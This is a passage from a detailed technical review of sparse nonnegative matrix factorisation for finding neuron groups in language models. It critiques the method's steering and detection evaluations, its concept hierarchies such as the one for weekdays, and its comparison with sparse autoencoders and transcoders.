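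*Retrieval is Enough* and *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) also report each concept's score at its best strength. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) shows how much selection can contribute in a related setting. It replaced SAE features with randomly chosen steering vectors and passed them through the same filter, which included a measure of steering consistency. The surviving vectors beat DiffMeans in five of the seven model-layer combinations where any survived.

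Shafran and colleagues treated all the methods alike, so choosing the best setting inflates every score and need not change the ranking. This is a good defence of the comparison with SAEs, though a method with more variable results still gains more from choosing the maximum. It is a weaker defence of the comparison with DiffMeans, because labelled examples already determine which sign of the direction represents the concept. The seven settings with the opposite sign will rarely help DiffMeans, whereas SNMF and SAE features can benefit from all 14. Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the setting on one set of texts and measuring the score on another.

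The sign also affects what a good score means. Because the coefficients are nonnegative, researchers know which sign of a group occurs in the text, but not whether that sign promotes the concept. If −f gives the best score, the group's natural activity probably suppresses the concept, which is the opposite of what its label might suggest. Shafran and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

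### Labels from the tokens a group promotes

In later layers, the label and the steering test use the same information. GPT-4o-mini writes the label from the tokens with the highest and lowest values in W_U LayerNorm(f), and the researchers then add f to see whether the text expresses that label. In the last layer, no attention or MLP layers lie between f and the output, so amplifying f raises the logits of almost exactly the tokens that the label describes. A good score there shows that these tokens form a recognisable theme and that the text remains readable, but it is weak evidence that the label correctly predicted anything.

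Success is less automatic in layer 23 than in layer 31, because eight more layers process the intervention. Layer 23 still scores higher, so the overlap between label and test cannot explain all of the results. The overlap also applies to every method, since the researchers used the same kind of label for SAE features and DiffMeans directions.

A more serious problem is that steering and detection can test different labels for the same group. The detection test always uses a label based on the texts that activate the group. One feature from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, is active in sentences about business competition but promotes words about war. It could pass the detection test as "business competition" and the steering test as "war", but neither result would support the claim that a single concept connects its input to its output. To support that claim in later layers, the researchers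 would have to steer towards the input-based label as well, or check that the two labels agree.

### One prompt and two base models

The same direction can have a strong effect after one prompt and none after another. Shafran and Geva explain this by writing the change in the total probability of a concept's tokens, for a small intervention v, as a product of three factors:

σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

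Here J converts a small change in the activations into changes in the scores of all tokens, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ_p and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the intervention affects the output overall. For small interventions, setting the KL divergence fixes this factor, but the other two still depend on the prompt.

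The middle factor equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens before steering. The factor is 0.3 when P is 10 per cent and about 0.03 when P is 0.1 per cent, so with the other factors equal, the same small push adds about nine times as much probability in the first case. Larger interventions showed a similar pattern. At strengths that kept fluency at 80 per cent of the maximum, the most likely 2.5 per cent of tokens received about 94.5 per cent of the increase in probability.

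The prompt "I think that" leads easily to opinions and everyday subjects, but rarely to program code. A group for a programming language could therefore score badly on this prompt even if it works well in the middle of a technical document. The correlation, which Shafran and Geva call alignment, can even be negative in some contexts, where the direction suppresses its concept. A high or low score on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a group's general effect. Using the same prompt for every method does not fully solve the problem, because SNMF and the public SAEs have different concepts.

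The experiments also used base models, which continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Shafran and colleagues therefore left out AxBench's third score, which measures instruction following. Their results do not show whether a chatbot steered with neuron groups could still answer the question it was asked.

### Checking the judge

All of these scores depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgement. Researchers can check such a judge by having people rate the same texts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a study of this kind, with 296 steered texts from five methods. The raters scored fluency before they saw the instruction or the concept, so that neither could influence the score. The study left out concepts such as punctuation marks and function words, because successful steering towards them looks the same as damaged text. The same problem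 could lower the scores of some SNMF groups. If steering with a comma group makes the model write a long string of commas, the effect matches the group's label, but the fluency score and the harmonic mean will both be close to zero.

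## Finding the neurons that related concepts share

Detection and steering scores measure one group at a time. Shafran and colleagues also claim that groups for related concepts share neurons, and that this sharing follows a hierarchy, from "day of the week" down to "weekend" and then "Saturday". To look for this hierarchy, they factorised the groups.

### Factorising the groups

Let Z₀ be the feature matrix from the first factorisation. The second factorisation approximates Z₀ as Z₁Y₁, where Z₁ contains fewer, broader groups. Each column of Y₁ records how strongly each broad group is present in one of the original, narrow groups.

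In this invented example, Z₀ has three groups and five neurons:

| | Saturday | Sunday | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neuron 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With k = 2, the best broad groups are (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3, 1). The first is the average of Saturday and Sunday, and has a coefficient of 1 in both. Neuron 1, which the two days share, keeps its full weight, while the neurons that distinguish them drop to half. The squared error of 1 comes entirely from losing the difference between the two days.

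Shafran and colleagues repeated this step with ranks of 400, 200, 100 and 50, following a procedure that Song and Lee designed for NMF in 2013. Smaller ranks encourage more general patterns. To draw the hierarchy, the researchers linked each broad group to the narrow groups in which it has the largest coefficients, and dropped links below a fixed threshold. They labelled the broad groups from text, as before, using the product Y₁Y₀ to find the tokens at which each one is present. (The paper prints the product in the opposite order, which the sizes of the matrices do not allow.)

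Each level only approximates the one below it, so errors accumulate. The last stage therefore adjusts all the levels together by gradient descent to minimise

½ ‖A − Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁Y₀‖²

In this joint fit, the whole product has a rank of at most 50 because Z₃ has only 50 columns. If the researchers recompute the 400 narrow groups as Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁, each is a mixture of the same 50 broad groups, and related groups will share neurons partly because the loss requires it. Shafran and colleagues do not explain how they update Z₀, Z₁ and Z₂, which do not appear in the loss, or how they keep the coefficients nonnegative and the groups sparse at this stage.

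### From single days to "day of the week"

The main example uses GPT-2 Small and the 200 sentences about units of time. The groups at the bottom of the hierarchy are for single days. Higher up, one group is present in contexts that mention Saturday, Sunday or the word "weekend", and others cover the middle and the end of the week. A group for "day of week" sits above these.

Any factorisation with a smaller k has to merge groups, so broad groups alone prove little. Which groups merge is more informative, because the procedure doesn't force Saturday to join Sunday rather than March. However, some of the 400 narrow groups may describe single sentences, and merging them may only restore a concept that the first factorisation split.

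Shafran and colleagues also built hierarchies from a general dataset. They asked GPT-4o for 50 random nouns, looked up parts and subtypes of each in ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts, and had another language model write 873 sentences about them. In the first layer, groups about dining merged with each other, as did groups about music. In one case the merged groups had similar syntax but different meanings, so groups with a common parent don't always share a concept. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the hierarchy makes sense.

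### Counting shared neurons

A more direct way to find shared neurons is to compare the groups' largest weights. Let Z̄ be a copy of Z with a 1 for each group's top neurons and a 0 everywhere else. In the example above, with two top neurons per group, the overlaps are

Z̄ᵀZ̄ = [2, 1, 0; 1, 2, 0; 0, 0, 2]

The Saturday and Sunday groups share one neuron, and neither shares any with the Python group. The SNMF paper prints the formula for this comparison as Z̄Z̄ᵀ, which has a row and a column for every neuron and gives the number of groups each pair of neurons shares. The paper's heat map has groups on both axes, so the researchers presumably calculated Z̄ᵀZ̄, which gives the number of neurons each pair of groups shares.

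The heat map compares the seven groups for days with randomly chosen groups. The day groups share many neurons with each other and few with the random groups. Saturday and Sunday share more with each other than with the five working days, and the working days also share more with each other than with the weekend. Two random sets of 154 neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small would share about 154² / 3,072 ≈ 8. The randomly chosen groups are a better baseline than this figure, because some neurons are active on many kinds of text and belong to many groups.

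Shafran and colleagues conclude from the larger numbers on the diagonal that each day also has neurons of its own, but the larger numbers don't show this. A diagonal entry only counts a group's top neurons and can never be smaller than the other entries in its row. If three groups contain neurons 1 and 2, neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 1 and 3, the diagonal entries are 2 and the others are 1, but no neuron belongs to only one group or to all three. Finding the neurons common to all the days requires intersecting all seven sets, and finding a day's own neurons requires removing every neuron that appears in another day's set.

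The ambiguity of groups that share neurons also affects overlap counts. In the earlier example with three equally good factorisations, the two groups always share one neuron, but it is a different neuron each time. In two of the three, the shared neuron also has opposite signs in the two groups, which the count does not reflect.

### Amplifying core and exclusive neurons

Shafran and colleagues then tested the causal effect of the shared neurons in GPT-2 Large. The core neurons belong to the groups for all seven days, and a day's exclusive neurons belong only to that day's group. The researchers gave the model the prompt "I think that", amplified one set of neurons at a time and measured the change in each day's logit, the score from which the model calculates a token's probability.

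| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
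| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The core neurons raise every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raise that day's logit, from 0.5 for Tuesday to 4.5 for Thursday. They lower the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons raise Wednesday's logit by 0.6, and Saturday's neurons raise Sunday's by 0.7.

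Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Tuesday's neurons raise Tuesday's logit only slightly, but they lower every other day's by at least 2.2, so Tuesday gains at least 2.7 on each of them. Saturday's neurons raise Saturday's logit much more, but Saturday gains only 1.7 on Sunday. Measured by the lead over the nearest other day, Wednesday's neurons are the most selective, at 5.2, and Saturday's are the least.

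In all seven rows for exclusive neurons, the largest increase is for the matching day. If the largest value in each row fell on a random day, the chance of this would be about one in 800,000. This result is among the best evidence for the method because it connects the text that activates a group with the group's effect on the output, a connection that is often missing between the separate labels in the detection and steering tests.

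The evidence for the core neurons is weaker. The table contains only days, so it does not show whether amplifying the core neurons raises days more than other words. An increase of about 5.5 would mean little if the names of months, or capitalised words in general, rose by the same amount. Shafran and colleagues also don't report the results of amplifying random neurons, how many neurons each set contains or how strongly they amplified them. Thursday's large effect could come from a larger set of neurons.

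If the effects added up, amplifying the core together with Monday's exclusive neurons would raise Monday by 7.8 and the other days by 4.3 to 5.2. The core would make some day likely, and the exclusive neurons would determine which one. But the researchers amplified the two sets separately, and the later layers are nonlinear, so this sum is only a prediction.

### The coverage test

To check whether the pattern holds beyond weekdays, Shafran and colleagues factorised activations from the general dataset twice, with ranks of 500 and 200. They called a narrow group a child of a broad group if it accounted for at least 2.5 per cent of the broad group's total coefficients. They then tested every broad group with two or more children.

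They then amplified each parent and each child separately on 20 prompts and listed the tokens whose logits rose most. Coverage is the share of tokens in the children's top-10 lists that also appear in the parent's top-50 list. As a control, they paired each parent with the same number of randomly chosen narrow groups.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parents tested | 93 | 67 |
| Coverage of actual children | 0.46 | 0.37 |
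| Coverage of random groups | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mean coverage per child | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Diversity of actual children | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Parents clearly have more in common with their children than with random groups. But more than half of the children's strongest tokens are missing from the parents' lists, even though each parent's list is five times as long as a child's.

Diversity measures how different the children's lists are. It equals 1 minus the fraction of all distinct listed tokens that appear on every child's list. Shafran and colleagues interpret the high values as evidence that children specialise in different concepts. But those values fit badly with the weekday example. If Monday's and Tuesday's groups contain the same core neurons, and these raise all seven days, both groups should have most of the days among their top tokens. In general, siblings with a strong shared core should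 have similar lists and therefore low diversity. The measure may miss some similarity, since a single unusual child can leave no token common to every list. Comparing children in pairs would show whether the core pattern is common or peculiar to weekdays.

### A stronger control

Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies are properties of the model's activations and not artefacts of SNMF. The random pairing is too weak a control to support this, because the factorisation builds the parents from their children. Before the procedure removes small weights and fine-tunes the result, each parent is a weighted sum of the narrow groups, just as each group in the first factorisation is a weighted sum of the table's columns. If every child has only one parent, the parent is a weighted average of its children. Multiplying by W_V preserves sums, so the parent's direction in the residual stream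 is the same weighted average of the children's directions. For small interventions, the changes in the logits also roughly add up. A token that one child promotes strongly will therefore tend to appear on the parent's list, whatever effects the other children have.

This would happen even with unrelated groups. In the example with five neurons, the average of the Saturday and Python groups is (1, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 0.5). Amplifying it would probably promote tokens for both concepts, although the two groups share no neurons. A randomly chosen group was not used to build the parent, so its coverage should be low whether or not the model has a hierarchy.

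A better control would build an artificial parent for each real one by averaging the same number of unrelated narrow groups, using the real parent's weights and the same limit on the number of neurons. Researchers would then amplify the artificial parent to the same KL divergence and measure how well it covers the groups that went into it. Only coverage above this baseline would be evidence that the model's neurons are organised hierarchically. The baseline could be higher than 0.46.

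Researchers could also factorise activations from two separate sets of text, one with k = 200 and one with k = 500, and match broad and narrow groups by their neurons. Neither level would be built from the other, so if the matched groups also had similar effects on the output, the procedure could not have created the link. They would still need to compare the matches with equally broad groups that share fewer neurons, to avoid favouring average groups.

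### Feature splitting and absorption

Shafran and colleagues use the hierarchy to explain feature splitting in SAEs, where one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several more specific features in a larger one. For example, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. They describe the merging of neuron groups as the reverse of splitting, and suggest that splitting reflects how the model combines neurons and is not necessarily a side effect of training SAEs.

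Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found two features for tokens that start with L in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one for lower-case and one for capital letters. Anyone who wanted a single feature for the letter could use both together. Splitting is more inconvenient when no general feature remains. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, and notes that the problem gets worse as the SAE gets larger.

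Absorption is a more serious form of splitting, in which the general feature remains but is inactive on some of the examples it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B that was active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and it contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. This component was about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. When the researchers removed the component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

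The sparsity penalty causes this. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The activation for the word "short" is p + c. With separate features for p and c, both coefficients are 1 and the penalty is 2α. With the single feature (p + c)/√2, the coefficient is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41α. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the combined feature for its lower penalty, and the general "starts with S" feature becomes inactive on "short".

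Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four perpendicular directions. When the directions were active independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second direction could be active only with the first, the SAE combined the two in one feature, and the feature for the first direction became inactive whenever the second was present. The data came from random draws rather than a language model, so absorption can occur without shared neurons, although shared neurons may explain some cases of splitting. The researchers also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones.

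SNMF has no penalty on its coefficients, but fixing the number of groups, k, can have a similar effect. Suppose the core neurons are equally active on every day, and each day adds its own exclusive neurons. The factorisation could use one group for the core and seven for the exclusive neurons, or seven groups that each contain the core and one day's exclusive neurons. Both fit equally well, but the second leaves a group free for another pattern. The groups that Shafran and colleagues found for days are of the second kind, and like the feature for "short", each combines a general concept with a specific one.

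Their overlap is thus consistent with the factorisation having put two separate concepts, "weekday" and "Monday", into one group. The division into concepts depends on the method, but researchers could check directly in the activation matrix whether the core neurons are active on all seven days.

### Weekdays on a circle

Splitting could also occur because a concept needs more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) clustered similar SAE features and found that the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. Two features could span the plane of the circle, but both would have to be active to represent most points on it, so the sparsity penalty favours many features that each point towards a different part of the circle. Separate features for the seven days could therefore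 be parts of one two-dimensional representation.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also appear to use the circle. Both can often answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Engels and colleagues set the position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this affected the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 has the circle but answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about as many as guessing would give. The SNMF experiments on weekdays all used GPT-2 models, so it is unclear whether those models use the circle for anything.

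A shared core is compatible with a circle, since the seven days can share a large component and differ in their positions around it. The exclusive neurons' effects on other days are more informative. On a perfect circle, the similarity between two days, measured from the centre, is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. If the exclusive neurons followed this pattern, Monday's would promote Tuesday and strongly suppress Thursday. In the table for GPT-2 Large, the average change is −1.2 for neighbouring days, −1.8 for days two apart and −1.8 for days three apart. Neighbours are suppressed a little less, and both exceptions involve neighbours, but suppression does not increase steadily with distance. The exclusive neurons thus seem to distinguish seven separate days more than positions on a circle, although the averages hide large differences between rows.

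In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), including Geiger, who also worked on the SNMF paper, extend the geometric explanation to colours, temperatures and years. They found that SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B cover these curved structures in overlapping pieces, so different features respond to different days. Many sets of pieces can cover the same curve equally well, which could also explain why repeated SAE training runs find different features. On this view, the number of features after splitting depends on how the SAE divides the curve, and the pieces need not correspond to distinct groups of neurons.

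For weekdays, though, the pieces may correspond to real divisions. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved early-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Moving halfway towards the next day shifted the model's predictions of the time of day by less than 0.02 hours, compared with one to two hours for an equally large change in another direction. In ordinary text, the context mostly moved all seven days together without rotating them around the circle. Gupta et al. conclude that weekdays behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle, but caution that researchers do not fully understand what low sensitivity to such changes means.

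These results make it reasonable for an SAE or SNMF to represent the days separately, but they concern the residual stream and don't show which neurons produce the seven states. To test whether shared neurons cause splitting, researchers could train SAEs of several sizes on the same MLP activations. If shared neurons are the cause, features that split from a common parent should share its main neurons and each add some of their own. The researchers would also have to check how often the general feature is inactive on examples of its concept, to distinguish this kind of splitting from absorption. Shafran and colleagues report no such comparison.

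## Choosing between SNMF and dictionary learning

SNMF and SAEs both divide a layer's activations into features that researchers can label and amplify, and both can split one concept into several features. They differ in which numbers they keep sparse, how they handle new text and how many features they can find. Shafran and colleagues' experiments favour SNMF, but each comparison involved about a hundred features, and the SNMF groups came from only 200 sentences.

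### The two objectives

In the notation used so far, the two methods solve these problems:

- SNMF: minimise ‖A − ZY‖² over Z and Y, where Y ≥ 0 and each column of Z has at most p per cent nonzero weights
- SAE: minimise ‖A − ZY‖² + λR(Y) over Z and M, where Y = ReLU(MA) and each column of Z has length 1

The second line adapts Bhalla and colleagues' definition for SAEs and leaves out constant terms. The penalty R(Y) grows with the number or the size of the active coefficients. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients at each token.

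An SAE gives a short list of the concepts in a token, while SNMF gives a short list of the neurons behind a concept, because the two methods limit the nonzero entries in different matrices. If an SAE for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B keeps five features per token, five labels describe the token, but each feature can give a weight to all 14,336 neurons. An SNMF group involves only about 143 neurons, but all the groups can be present at the same token. Shafran and colleagues do not report how many groups are typically present at a token, so it is unclear how long an SNMF description of a sentence would be.

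Nothing prevents researchers from combining the two limits. They could apply the winner-take-all step to an SAE's features or penalise the coefficients in SNMF.

| | SNMF | Matched-capacity SAE | Public SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | neuron activations on 200 sentences | the same activations | MLP outputs on a large, general corpus |
| Number of features | 100 to 400 | 100 | tens of thousands or more |
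| What is sparse | neurons in each group | features at each token | features at each token |
| New text | solve a small problem per token | apply the encoder | apply the encoder |
| Weights on neurons | about 1% nonzero | all can be nonzero | none |

### New text

The other difference between the objectives is in how they obtain Y. An SAE learns the matrix M, which turns any activation vector into coefficients in one step. SNMF finds the coefficients for the training tokens directly and learns no rule for other tokens. To find the groups present in a new activation vector a, a researcher keeps Z fixed and solves a nonnegative least-squares problem:

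minimise ‖a − Zy‖² over y ≥ 0

With the groups (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0), the best coefficients for a new token with activations (2, −1, 1, 0) are 1.083 and −0.417 if there is no sign constraint. An encoder that calculates these numbers and applies ReLU gives 1.083 and 0. But when the second coefficient is 0, the best first coefficient is exactly 1, because 1.083 was best only in combination with the negative second coefficient. A trained encoder can learn to make smaller errors than this, but a single linear step followed by ReLU cannot give the best coefficients for every token. The extra error from using a learned encoder instead of solving for the coefficients exactly is called the amortisation gap.

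The gap is a tradeoff for speed on new text, which Barez and colleagues describe as the main advantage of SAEs over older dictionary learning methods. The older methods solve a separate problem for each token and sometimes find better dictionaries.

Speed hardly matters at the size of the SNMF experiments. With 100 sparse groups, a hundred steps of an iterative solver take about a million multiplications per token, compared with 1.4 million for the encoder of a 100-feature SAE. With 65,000 features, the solver would take about 1.9 billion and the encoder about 0.9 billion. The solver's total stays this low because each step only involves the few neurons in each group. These are rough estimates, and graphics processors handle the encoder's dense matrices more efficiently, but the computation needed to process new text would not by itself rule out a large SNMF.

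### What happens with more groups

Memory is one obstacle to using far more than 500 groups. With 100 million tokens and 32,000 groups, Y would have 3.2 trillion entries, whereas the size of an SAE's encoder does not depend on the amount of text. An SAE can also learn from small batches of tokens, while the SNMF algorithm described earlier uses the whole table in every pass. Shafran and colleagues point to work by Mairal and others that factorises large datasets in batches.

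The objective itself is a more basic problem, because a factorisation can have zero error on all possible text and still find nothing. If every neuron in a layer of Llama is given two groups, one with a weight of 1 on that neuron and one with a weight of −1, the resulting 28,672 groups reproduce any activation vector exactly with nonnegative coefficients. These groups are well within the limit of 143 neurons, but each is just an individual neuron. In Gemma-2-2B, 18,432 groups would be enough.

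If SNMF used as many groups as public SAEs have features, minimising the error would therefore not favour groups that match concepts over single neurons. Many sets of coefficients could also fit a new token equally well. Penalising the coefficients would help, because single-neuron groups need a separate coefficient for nearly every active neuron. SNMF would then limit both how many neurons are in each group and how many groups are active at each token.

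Projected gradient descent could handle such a penalty. Shafran and colleagues tried this method early on and found that it performed about as well as the multiplicative update, although they did not run a full comparison. A large SNMF is feasible in principle, but it would need a different objective, and the results with 100 groups may not hold for it.

### The matched-capacity SAE

To compare the methods on equal data, Shafran and colleagues trained SAEs with 100 features on the sentences they had used for SNMF, covering nine layers of Llama and five of Gemma. For each layer they tried 18 combinations of three learning rates and six sparsity settings. Three of the sparsity settings used TopK, keeping 3, 5 or 10 features per token, and the other three used an ordinary penalty at different strengths. They trained each of the 252 SAEs for 500 passes through the data and saved ten versions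 of each.

They chose among the 2,520 versions using new sentences, four for each concept. They counted the active features per token to measure sparsity, and recorded how much the model's predictions changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations. They combined the two measures for Llama but used only the change in predictions for Gemma, where including sparsity favoured SAEs with many dead features, which are inactive on every token.

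Dead SAE features are hard to revive. If ReLU sets a feature's coefficient to zero on every token, small changes to the feature's encoder weights don't affect the loss, so those weights receive no gradient that could make the feature active again. In a TopK SAE, features whose coefficients are never among the k largest have the same problem.

SNMF can also lose a group if all its coefficients reach zero. The update of Z inverts a matrix, and the published method adds a small constant to that matrix. This keeps the program running, but the lost group's weights also become zero. Shafran and colleagues do not report how often SNMF loses groups.

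An SAE with 100 features is also smaller than the method was designed for. Sparse coding, the theory behind SAEs, assumes a large dictionary and inputs that each use only a small part of it. In an SAE with 100 features that keeps 10 per token, the average feature is active on 10 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.08 per cent in an SAE with 65,000 features that keeps 50. A hundred features cannot cover everything in the 200 sentences if each is active on only a few tokens. SNMF avoids this problem because it does not limit how many groups can be active at a token.

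The SAE and SNMF have the same number of features but very different numbers of weights. In a layer of Llama, the SAE's encoder and decoder together have about 2.9 million weights, trained on perhaps 5,000 tokens. SNMF has about 14,300 nonzero weights in Z. It also has about half a million coefficients, but those describe the training tokens and aren't used in the later tests. Restricting each group to few neurons may therefore protect SNMF from overfitting a small dataset. That would be an advantage, but an SAE could share it if researchers made its features sparse in the same way.

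One run of SNMF needs a similar amount of computation to training an SAE. On Llama's layers, SNMF took an average of 3,325 passes to converge from random starting values, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and starting from k-means reduced the average to 1,484. With 5,000 tokens and 100 groups, 3,325 passes take about 50 trillion multiplications, compared with about 20 trillion for 500 passes of SAE training. The main saving with SNMF is in tuning, since Shafran and colleagues used the same settings in every layer of a model but had to search for SAE settings in each one.

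The result supports choosing SNMF over a standard SAE when working with a few hundred sentences and a hundred features. It does not show why SNMF does better, because the two methods differ in their optimisation, in where they put sparsity and in whether they use an encoder.

Older forms of dictionary learning, such as K-SVD, could help to separate these explanations. K-SVD has no encoder and alternates between finding sparse coefficients for each data point and improving the dictionary. Barez and colleagues recommend it for small, fixed sets of activations, which the SNMF experiments used. If K-SVD steered as well as SNMF, the SAE's low scores would probably come from its encoder or its training. If K-SVD did as badly as the SAE, the limit on features per token would be a better explanation.

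Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components whose activity is statistically independent, would be another useful baseline. Shafran and colleagues omitted it because earlier studies had found that it performed worse than SAEs. Barez and colleagues report that Liu and Han have since used ICA to obtain results comparable to those of SAEs, and that the earlier failures may have come from implementations poorly suited to neural network activations.

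### The public SAEs

Public SAEs avoid the problems of small dictionaries and little data, but comparing them with SNMF introduces other problems. One public SAE for Gemma has about 65,000 features, so the sample of 100 per layer covers about 0.15 per cent of them. These features were also picked at random, whereas the SNMF groups come from sentences written to illustrate particular concepts.

A fairer test would run the public SAE on the same 200 sentences, take the 100 features most active on them, and label those features with the same prompt. This would compare both methods on the same text.

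Another option is to compare the methods concept by concept. The AxBench steering benchmark tests every method on the same concepts. Shafran and colleagues say they could not do this because each unsupervised method finds its own features. But they built their dataset from 20 named concepts in Neuronpedia's catalogue. For each concept, they could have compared the SNMF group that best separated its ten sentences from the rest with the SAE feature that did so best. This would have left out the other groups but removed most of the uncertainty about whether one method had easier concepts.

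The detection scores are also computed in spaces of different sizes. SNMF compares groups with the activations of 14,336 neurons, whereas the public SAEs describe MLP outputs, which have 4,096 dimensions in Llama. Unrelated directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in larger spaces. For random vectors, the typical cosine similarity is about 0.008 in the first space and 0.016 in the second. If neutral sentences matched the features only by chance, this difference alone would raise SNMF's score by about 0.6, because a smaller neutral similarity means a higher score. Real activations are not random, so the effect could be much smaller. Shafran and colleagues could have removed it by mapping each group z to its direction W_V z and comparing that with the MLP output.

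Random sampling also gives a poor picture of how well SAEs can steer a model in practice. Some features respond clearly to a concept but have little influence on the output, and anyone steering a model would choose among the candidates. The average of 100 random features describes the dictionary as a whole, so it is little help in judging the best feature available for a given concept.

Bhalla and colleagues offer another explanation for weak steering. They found that SAEs split a curved concept across several features. Amplifying one of these features moves the activations in a straight line off the curve, into a region the model rarely uses. SNMF also steers in straight lines, so it can have the same problem. With only 100 groups, it may split the concept into fewer pieces, but if that explains its advantage, the advantage would shrink as the number of groups grew.

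An SAE's sparsity setting affects how finely it divides a curve. Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs with 512 features on artificial mixtures of known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions. Small groups of features described these shapes best when about four features were active per data point. When fewer were active, unrelated features shared each shape, and when more were active, many were redundant. Nobody knows the right setting for real activations in advance, so poor results from a badly tuned SAE can be mistaken for evidence against SAEs in general.

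GPT-4o-mini's judgements are probably not the main weakness of the steering comparison. Shafran and colleagues checked them against human ratings of 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8. Fifty examples are too few, though, to detect a slight bias in the scores towards one method.

### Prompts and supervised methods

Even if SNMF beat SAEs in a fair comparison, it might still not be a good way to steer a model, because simple baselines had already outperformed SAEs on AxBench. Barez and colleagues note that supervised probes also detected concepts better than SAEs did. The SNMF experiments included only one supervised method, DiffMeans.

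*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, included stronger baselines. It steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B using the same opening words, "I think that", and the same scoring prompts as the earlier paper. The baselines included ReFT-r1, a method from AxBench that learns a direction from labelled examples, and ordinary prompting, in which a sentence announcing the concept was placed before the opening words. Both did better than every unsupervised method, including the one the paper proposes.

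If the only aim is to make a model write about a known concept, a prompt is the obvious first choice. SNMF is more useful when nobody has named the concept in advance, or when researchers want to know which neurons produce the effect. Steering scores test whether a neuron group has the effect its label suggests, but they don't measure the benefit of knowing which neurons produce it.

### Transcoders and circuits

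Researchers who want to explain a computation need to know how features in one layer influence those in the next. Transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, were designed for this. Instead of reconstructing activations, a transcoder takes in an MLP layer's input h and predicts the layer's output:

MLP(h) ≈ Σ_i c_i f_i, with c = ReLU(Mh + b)

Each feature has an input direction (a row of M) that determines when it is active, and an output direction f_i that it adds to the residual stream. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to its own layer and all later ones.

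Barez and colleagues describe how a program called Circuit Tracer uses these directions. It replaces the model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders and keeps the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt. To calculate the direct influence of one feature on a later one, the program multiplies the first feature's activation by its output direction, carries the result through the attention layers and measures how well it matches the second feature's input direction. It then produces a graph in which each link between features is labelled with this influence.

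SNMF gives each group an output direction but no input direction. Whether a group is present depends on about 143 neurons, each applying its own nonlinear function to h, and on the other groups that could account for the same activations. Researchers therefore can't use the same formula to connect groups across layers.

But transcoders only imitate the MLP layer. Their hidden units are not the model's neurons, and whatever they fail to reproduce is missing from the graph. Barez and colleagues call cross-layer transcoders extremely expensive. An SNMF group consists of the model's own neurons, so researchers can switch off or amplify them while the rest of the layer works normally.

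Researchers can also build circuits from neurons without a dictionary, as Arora and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement. A list of 200 neurons is hard to read, but SNMF could help by sorting the neurons into groups that are active together. Researchers could then test whether amplifying or removing whole groups preserves the circuit's behaviour.

### Regions instead of directions

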